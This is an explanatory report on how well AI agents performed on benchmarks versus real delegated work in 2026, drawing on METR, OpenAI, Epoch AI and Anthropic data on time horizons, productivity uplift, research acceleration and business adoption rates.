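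| Task | Result in February 2026 | When he gave AI an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs an economic model | Worked, but with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to correct | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | Copied the main text and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

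He made about forty comments on the article over two rounds, and each round fixed some problems but introduced others. One person's opinion of three tasks isn't a benchmark, and the agents he used are now old. But he judged the work by whether he would use it, which is the standard that matters to an employer. He also expected the article to take longer than the website, partly because there is no good way to score writing, even though he found the article easier to do himself.

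### Will these skills catch up?

One reading of this evidence is that current training methods won't soon make agents good at work that no automatic test can grade. On this view, agents improve at tasks a program can score, and the improvement doesn't carry over well to other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have accelerated in the same way. Developers could train directly on one hard-to-check benchmark, but that may not help with others. In the discussion of *TASTE*, someone apparently on its team argues that models would already be much stronger if this kind of training were easy to generalise.

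Todd thinks verifiability is a matter of degree. The methods developers use to train models on checkable work also work on tasks that are harder to check, though they take longer, and some of what models learn from checkable work carries over. He thinks people mistake AI's weaker performance on these harder-to-check tasks for slow improvement, when it is only a couple of years behind. His best evidence is LMCA, where models will match human experts at scoring philosophical arguments in the first half of 2028 if they keep improving at the rate they have since 2023. He accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, though probably still fast.

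A lot depends on whether a model can stand in for the human grader. METR's August 2025 study noted that if AI judges can give useful scores on messier work, the gap between tests and reviewers is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. The results on LMCA and TASTE are relevant here because both measure how well a model judges. A model that agrees with experts on only 60% of research proposals would be a poor grader for training another model to write them. If judging improves as Todd expects, training models on work that no automatic test can grade should become much cheaper.

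But some of the trends Todd cites, such as rising spending on AI for law and growing sales of partly AI-generated books, measure how much people use AI rather than how good its work is. Most of the others come from tasks that can be scored, and developers can train AI on tasks with consistent scores. Epoch AI compares this to searching under a streetlight. Todd's charts largely omit the work that matters most to the sceptics, such as choosing a research programme, because it produces too few results to chart.

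Todd seems to be right about work that a panel of experts can grade consistently within a few hours or days, like the legal tasks. Agents still do much of this work poorly, but they have improved quickly. There is very little evidence either way about work whose value emerges only after years.

### What trend data would separate the two readings?

A large gap between checkable and harder-to-check work could be a delay rather than a fundamental barrier. Suppose the length of checkable task that agents can finish doubles every four months, and that they are exactly two years behind on work that is harder to check. Two years contains six doublings, so the checkable tasks they can finish would be 64 times as long as the harder-to-check ones (2⁶ = 64). Yet in two years, agents would be able to finish harder-to-check tasks as long as the checkable ones they can finish today.

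The growth rates matter more. If the harder-to-check work also doubles every four months, the ratio stays at 64 and the lag at two years. If it doubles only every eight months, the ratio grows to about 180 within a year and the lag to two and a half years, and the lag keeps growing by six months every year.

Epoch AI cites METR's finding that agents' time horizons on visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but grew at about the same rate. At the two doublings a year that Epoch AI assumes, agents were about three years behind the headline figures on these tasks. However, a program can check many of these tasks, so the finding doesn't show that work needing a human judge will follow the same pattern.

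Only METR's March study directly compares how fast agents' scores rise when maintainers grade the work and when automatic tests do, and its evidence is weak. Scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly with maintainers, which favours the sceptics, but the standard error was 5.5 points. For models that were the best of their time, the difference was only 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap between the two kinds of scores could be widening, constant or narrowing.

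The most useful test would be to repeat the maintainer study with each new generation of models, using code written after they were trained. The results would support Todd if the lag stayed near two years, or the sceptics if it grew with every generation. It would also help to repeat METR's evaluation-design task, particularly if the staff also rated human designs without knowing who wrote them. Another test would be to train a model on one hard-to-check task, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and see whether it improves on another, such as TASTE.

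Reliable trends on hard-to-verify work may take a while to appear. Faisal notes that METR has few judgment tasks, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain difficult to establish. How well agents choose research directions is even harder to study, because several generations of models may be released and replaced before anyone knows whether an agent chose well.

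## Does success on benchmarks carry over to real work?

METR puts the best agents' 50% time horizon at about a working week. When researchers at OpenAI give agents real tasks of two to four hours, the agents finish slightly less than half of them without help. So ability on benchmarks does carry over to real work, but at much shorter task lengths, though it is hard to say how much shorter.

### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

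A delegated task is a piece of real work that a person hands to an agent. Some of the best data on such tasks come from AI companies, whose researchers use agents all day. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI measures success with an agentic classifier, an AI system that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

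This method is less rigorous than METR's, since the task lengths are estimates and a classifier can mistake a plausible result for a correct one. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably overstates the agents' success rate, because vague requests tend to be harder to complete and to judge.

In November OpenAI updated its method and compared March with October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. (An intervention is a correction or instruction from a person while the agent is at work.)

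Success rates vary widely across the kinds of work in these averages. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). A manager who knew only the average would trust agents too little to monitor training runs and too much to write inference and serving code.

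In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed with agents. Counting only unassisted successes would leave out most of these tasks. Someone may not mind correcting an agent twice to save an afternoon, but the unassisted rate matters more to a firm that wants to leave agents running overnight.

OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October success rates don't contradict this, since the definition sets no minimum success rate and assumes human direction. But they do show that a system can meet the definition without being reliable.

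Some effects can be seen without a classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, which is less focused on code. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title. None met the standard for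 an employee, though those two have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number.

Besides the preference for tasks that are easy to grade, Hong and colleagues give two reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

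### Naam's estimate of the gap

The benchmark-to-work gap is the ratio between an agent's time horizon on benchmark tasks and its horizon on delegated tasks, at the same success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates this gap for OpenAI and for Google, which published data on its staff's use of agents in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the estimated benchmark horizon is 33 times the horizon on tasks delegated internally at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The same comparison using AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

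The calculation has four steps.

1. Take the model's ECI score.
2. Convert the score into the 80% time horizon that METR would be expected to find for such a model.
3. Estimate from the company's own data the length of task at which its agents succeed 80% of the time.
4. Divide the first horizon by the second.

The second step gives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. Naam reports that this is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The smaller ratios, 33 and 41, come from comparing each company's data with the models it was using rather than with the best available. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, those models have benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

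OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. The method is to treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of two to four hours and four to eight hours) and draw METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
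| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October curve reaches 80% at 16 minutes, which is reassuringly close to Naam's 12. But the 16-minute figure is a fragile extrapolation from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have barely changed.

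Comparing the 50% horizons is therefore safer. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes. That is still a big gap, though only about half of Naam's figure for OpenAI.

### How well does the estimate hold up?

One objection is that ECI is a poor guide to time horizons. It includes skills that have little to do with delegated research, and models have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall (164) but higher on software (167). Converting Astra's overall score to a time horizon would overstate its ability on software tasks.

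An error of two points is small, probably equivalent to a month or two of progress. The error in the conversion itself may be larger. If the best 50% horizon was about 40 hours in November, and 80% horizons are a fifth or a sixth as long, as METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest, then the best 80% horizon was seven or eight hours. Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for models that were available more than two months earlier. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably several times too high. The ratios of 33 and 41 are much more plausible, because they are based on horizons of six to seven hours, which are consistent with METR's measurements.

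Impossible and vague requests are a more serious problem. METR's designers remove broken tasks from the benchmark, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or change their mind halfway through. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80% of them. If that were the case at OpenAI, its agents' success rates on the remaining tasks would be 57.5% and 44% in October, and the same curve would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16, shrinking the gap by a factor of nearly three.

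The share of impossible tasks is unknown, and so is how well people would do on the same requests. This matters a lot at 80%, because a skilled person might fall short of that on some of OpenAI's tasks too. The maintainers in METR's March study accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

The two sides of the ratio may also be based on different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own researchers would need, which would be shorter for the same work. If newcomers took three times as long, correcting for this would cut the gap by another factor of three. Together with the correction for impossible tasks, that would reduce Naam's 33 to about four.

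These corrections are guesses, and others would have the opposite effect. OpenAI leaves out uncertain outcomes, and researchers presumably delegate little of the work they expect agents to fail at. The gap is very likely real, since the maintainers' reviews and Epoch AI's tests also showed agents doing worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. But its size could be anywhere from a few times to several tens of times.

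Differences between companies don't explain it, because Google's ratio is similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic could be an exception, but it hasn't published comparable success rates, and Naam criticises it for this. It instead measures the share of AI research and development work that Claude led, weighted by how long the work would take people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The share can't be converted into a time horizon, because a task can count as led by Claude however often a person stepped in.

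### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon (the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time) grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. The March and October estimates for delegated tasks support this at the 80% level, but not clearly at 50%. At METR's doubling times of 3.6 to 4.3 months, benchmark horizons would have grown by a factor of three to four over those seven months. The implied 50% horizon on delegated tasks grew only slightly more slowly, by a factor of 2.6, while the implied 80% horizon grew by a factor of 1.3. Agents seem to have become much better at finishing work that takes several hours while remaining unreliable on short jobs.

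Another explanation is that researchers changed what they asked agents to do. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this, but the two-hour tasks that people delegate may also have become harder. If so, an agent could improve a lot while its success rate stayed flat.

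Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents do well and stopped delegating the rest, which would raise success rates without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that, for this reason, its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Nobody knows whether the gap is growing, because the data come from one company and cover seven months, and impossible requests hold down the 80% horizon in particular. A company could find out by saving a sample of delegated tasks and testing each new model on all of them.

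### Do agents make people faster?

An agent that fails half the time can still save its user a lot of work if failures are quick to spot, but having to check everything can make even a usually successful agent a waste of time. METR has tried to measure the net effect by timing people.

In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. This result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, says that more recent models seem to speed developers up materially.

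METR also concluded in February that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. If AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the others, all ten take 6 hours 40 minutes instead of 10 hours, a speed-up of 1.5 times. But if the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no speed-up. METR therefore thinks the true effect was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

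Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time per task is a misleading measure of their productivity. A developer who takes an hour and a half per task working alone might take two hours with an agent while supervising three tasks at the same time. Each task takes longer, but the developer finishes more than twice as many in a day.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, that avoids both problems. METR gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run as fast as possible. It randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

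Nobody could withhold a task from the pilot, and it measured active human time, so time spent waiting for an agent didn't count against the agent. But the pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. It also used only one task, where the goal was to improve a number, and agents do best on that kind of work. They might help much less with a project that someone has to define first.

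Asking people how much faster they work is cheaper but much less reliable. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, citing its small sample, its framing and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. OpenAI's November survey took a less direct approach, asking researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, the first figure would mean that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). However, the researchers did not actually have to work with a smaller team.

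### Is research at Anthropic going twice as fast?

METR has also tried to measure how fast a whole company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

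METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

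When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-off jump with the Claude Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The analysis is informal and uses few data points, but it is a reason not to assume that the acceleration will compound.

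METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Outsiders can't check much of this, so they have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

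There are some reasons to trust that judgment. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't looking for confirmation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up the development of better AI.) Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

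Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it, though she didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe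 from them was low.

In the October safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google, by contrast, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, though agents have automated some components. Both assessments could be right. Anthropic may be ahead, or Google may want more evidence of acceleration than faster progress on benchmarks, which is mainly what METR's public figures measure.

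### Why faster tasks don't always mean more output

Suppose agents speed up a fraction f of someone's work by a factor s and leave the rest alone. If the person goes on doing the same mix of work, their output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers originally used to work out how much a faster component speeds up a computer. If writing code and running experiments take 60% of a researcher's time, and agents make both five times as fast, the researcher's output rises to only 1.9 times what it was. With infinitely fast agents, it would rise to 2.5 times. To double output, agents would have to make the coding and experiments six times as fast.

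The remaining work also becomes more important. In the fivefold case, it grows from 40% of the researcher's time to 77%. OpenAI expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks. Choosing what to work on is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. Very little of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed in November still criticised the agents' research judgment.

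Agents can also add to the remaining work. The same researchers complained about "AI slop", which somebody has to read before rejecting. The Rundown AI points to the large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. As agents produce more candidate results, laboratories may need to spend more time checking them.

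Computing power is another limit. A researcher who designs experiments twice as fast can't run twice as many if the chips are already in use. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents weren't the only cause. OpenAI thinks computing power may become a more important limit as others ease.

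Amdahl's law can also underestimate the gain, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. A researcher might run a two-minute check that they would have skipped if it took an afternoon. This extra work has some value, but usually less than work people were already willing to do by hand, so counting all the time it would have taken a person as time saved would exaggerate the benefit.

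The same limits apply outside research. An agent might match a bookkeeper's March bank statement in two minutes instead of two hours. But if a supplier doesn't explain a disputed invoice until Thursday, the bookkeeper still can't close the accounts before then.

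## How widely are agents used, and for what?

Published adoption figures range from under 1% to nearly 90%, depending on whom the researchers count and what they count as use. Most are probably accurate for what they measure. But most cover AI of any kind, including chatbots, not just agents.

### Five measures of adoption

Headline writers tend to confuse five measures of agent use. Access means someone could use an agent if they wanted to. Trial means they have used one at least once. Regular use means they keep using it, for example every week. Intensity is how much they use it, in hours or money. Depth is how long a task they hand over and how little of the result they check.

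Imagine an accounting firm with 200 employees.

| Measure | At the imaginary firm | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All 200 employees have a subscription that includes an agent | 100% |
| Trial | 120 have given it at least one task | 60% |
| Regular use | 30 give it work every week | 15% |
| Intensity | Its tasks would have taken people 640 of the 32,000 hours that the staff work in a month | 2% |
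| Depth | 96 of those hours are on tasks longer than a day whose results nobody checks line by line | 0.3% |

A journalist could truthfully report any of these as the firm's adoption rate. A survey of businesses would record only that the firm uses agents, just as it would for a firm where agents did half the work.

Trial use is especially easy to confuse with regular use in cumulative data. In its research on small businesses' payments, JPMorganChase calls a business an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, and a user only in periods when it pays. The number of adopters could therefore keep rising even if most of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

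### What surveys and payment records show

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% had done so in the period ending 3 May. TechInformed cites a government working paper that puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter.

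The question doesn't mention agents, so a shop that uses a chatbot to polish its adverts counts. The Census figure is therefore more a rough upper limit on the share of firms using agents than an estimate of it. The limit is only rough because staff may use AI that their firm hasn't formally adopted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed more detailed answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those the Bureau contacted. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for their own tasks.

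Payment records give a much higher figure. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's rate for September as 55.9%. This measure misses free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers may also be keener on new software than most businesses.

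Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) attributes the undercount to the Census question, which until November 2025 covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, supports this explanation, showing that the broader wording raised the reported rate in manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, from about 5% to 12%. But even with the broader wording, Ramp's figure is still more than twice the Bureau's.

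Allen draws on a quarterly survey of US workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), describes a telephone survey of businesses. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the UK's AI adoption rate doubled in a year.

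Two sources cover agents specifically. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and Johnston and colleagues study OpenAI's Codex.

| Source | Sample | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses, nationally representative | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% (May 2026) |
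| Ingham, on the UK government survey | 3,503 UK businesses | Use of AI | 32%, up from 16% (early 2026) |
| Allen, on a survey of individuals | US workers | Generative AI at work | 41% at all, 12% daily (November 2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Benaich, on Ramp's data | More than 85,000 US businesses | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
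| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | The organisation is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of large organisations, 22% of others (mid-2026) |
| Johnston and colleagues | People on company plans who used ChatGPT or Codex in the past 28 days | Used Codex at least once in that time | 17.3% (June 2026) |

In McKinsey's survey, agent adoption among large organisations (those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue) rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while adoption among smaller ones stayed at 22%. Over the first five months of 2026, the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold. These findings are consistent if much of the growth came from more people using agents at organisations that already had them, though the samples are too different to be sure.

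### How a survey can find that 96% of organisations use agents

A software vendor can honestly report that 96% of the organisations it surveyed use agents even if 90% of teams don't, because an organisation usually counts as a user if any part of it uses one. For example, if each team independently has a 10% chance of using an agent, a company with 30 teams has a 96% chance of containing at least one team that does (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96).

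Vendors also tend to survey the companies they hope to sell to, which are often large. Only 0.9% of US firms have 250 or more employees, according to Allen, but those firms employ 56% of workers. In the Census data, 37% of those large firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate of 50–60% for very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

Who answers the questions may matter even more. Allen cites a survey of senior leaders which implies that 78% of the US workforce is at firms that have adopted AI. The Census Bureau's figure is 18% of firms, and Allen thinks the gap is mainly due to differences in the samples and in whether researchers count firms or workers. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose only to 32%, which explains less than a quarter of the 60-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes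 from how people interpret the question. For example, a chief executive might count a pilot project that the office manager filling in the Census form doesn't know about. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI.

The word "agent" also inflates survey figures, because respondents may apply it to a chatbot that searches the web or to a fixed workflow. Stricter questions produce much lower figures, and vendors that sell agents have little reason to ask them. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI somewhere, but far fewer said they were scaling agents.

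### What people ask Codex to do

OpenAI's study of Codex is the best public evidence on how deeply people use agents. Johnston and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to estimate from people's requests how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. The requests came from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data.

According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 80.6% of sampled users made at least one request in May worth more than 30 minutes of human work. The share who made a request worth more than an hour was 70.2%, up from 35.4% in December, and the share who made one worth more than eight hours was 25.6%, up from 2.1%.

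These are shares of users, so they don't show what share of requests are that long. Someone who makes 100 requests a month, each with a 0.3% chance of being a full day's work, has a 26% chance of making at least one such request (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). So even if 25.6% of users made such a request, only about three requests in a thousand could be that long. The share of users would also rise if people made more requests of the same kind. These figures also count requests whether or not the agent succeeded, and agents still fail at much of the long work people give them.

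Fewer than 1% of the individuals who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to 11 June used Codex, though OpenAI offers it even on its free plan. If a quarter of those Codex users hand over a day's work at least once a month, they make up fewer than 0.3% of OpenAI's individual users.

The estimated durations are rough. Johnston and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 competitive programming problems and found a correlation of 0.65 between the estimates and the average time of the five fastest solvers. The estimates are good enough to show that requests are getting longer, but the test problems were short, so they are a poor check on estimates of a day or more. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

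People other than software developers were the fastest-growing group of Codex users. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, their number grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among users on company plans. Both groups started very small, and some of the growth reflects wider access, since OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free and cheapest plans during that period.

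The way the study sorts people may also exaggerate this growth. According to a note on the chart, the researchers classified users by what they did in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Anyone who tried Codex in August but had given up by June would then have no label, and leaving those people out would make the starting number too small.

OpenAI sells Codex, and outsiders can't check the data. The paper's headline measure, the share of people who have made at least one long request, is also flattering. But the paper includes the under-1% figure, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out. We trust the direction of these trends more than their size.

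In OpenAI's non-technical departments, such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the text that staff generated with the company's tools rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. These employees have no usage limits, plenty of training and colleagues who build the product, so few other organisations should expect to move as quickly.

### A few people account for much of the use

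Most people who use AI at work don't use it much. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours a week. TechInformed reports that among businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, the median spends $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% spends $7,401. Ramp includes rented chips in these totals, so some of the top spenders may be developing AI rather than using agents.

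OpenAI's researchers use far more. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day through coding agents, and its researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. That $7,000 a day is close to what the top 1% of Ramp's businesses spend per employee in a month. At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 of computing over a working year.

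Those amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, not on its own computing costs. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This measures running time, not output, so it doesn't mean agents did three times as much as people.

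Heavy users also differ in how many agents they run at once. In the week before 11 June, 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once.

The pattern is similar in open-source software. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examines 25,264 code changes that agents proposed to 2,361 projects, or about 11 per project. Heavy use was concentrated in a fairly small subset of projects, and in the larger projects only a small fraction of contributors worked with agents.

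This concentration makes totals a poor measure of how many people have changed the way they work. Among engineers on OpenAI's company plans, Codex produced 88.3% of all the text generated by Codex and ChatGPT together. Its share for the average engineer was only 26.8%, because most engineers hadn't used Codex at all. The total was much higher because the engineers who did use Codex used it heavily.

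### Software compared with other fields

Agents are most common in software. McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaling them in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in its chat product, even though coding was moving to Claude Code.

Codex accounted for 1.9% of the average legal user's output, about a fourteenth of the figure for engineers. But it accounted for 17.6% of the output of all legal users combined, so a few of them seem to use it heavily.

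Finance shows that AI can be used much more widely than agents. In the Census data, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms use AI, well above the national average, and Allen reports that 63% of the sector's workers use generative AI at work. Yet people who mainly do finance or accounting work make up only about 1% of Codex users outside OpenAI. Some finance workers presumably use other companies' agents, but the contrast suggests that much of the sector's AI use is still conversation.

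Healthcare trails finance and professional services in overall AI use. Part of the gap comes from how statisticians classify firms. Drug companies, which are probably heavy users, count as manufacturers, and many life-science laboratories count as professional services. People doing healthcare or life-science work make up 1–2% of Codex users outside OpenAI.

Customer service is the hardest of these fields to compare because companies that automate their support often build agents into their own systems, where neither Codex data nor a general question about AI would reveal them. OpenAI's support staff generated 32 times as much text with AI in June as in the previous November, but that is weak evidence about ordinary call centres.

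Agents built into company software may also work with less supervision than those that people use directly. A September 2025 Anthropic report found that 77% of business uses through its programming interface were automation, in which people hand over a task rather than work through it with the model. The share was about 50% in its chat product. These figures are more than a year old, and they don't measure how carefully people checked the results.

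### Memory and runs of several days

The closest public measure of persistent memory is the use of skills, which are saved instructions or procedures that Codex can apply to later tasks. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Among OpenAI staff, the share was 96.2%.

These figures are a poor guide to how many people use agents that learn from experience. Skills include ones that OpenAI installs for everybody, such as image generation, and ones that a colleague wrote, and using either doesn't rely on anything the agent learned. The figures also leave out notes that an agent keeps for itself. Custom skills, such as a team's own procedure for preparing a monthly report, are more relevant. Johnston and colleagues say that the use of custom skills is growing and is more common on company plans than on individual ones.

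There is even less evidence about runs of several days. Johnston and colleagues added up how long each person's agents ran in a day. The median at OpenAI on 11 June was 2.5 hours, and the heaviest 1% of users recently averaged about 71 hours or more, so those users must have had several agents running at once. Their total could come from three agents working around the clock or 20 working three and a half hours each, so it doesn't show how long any single run lasted.

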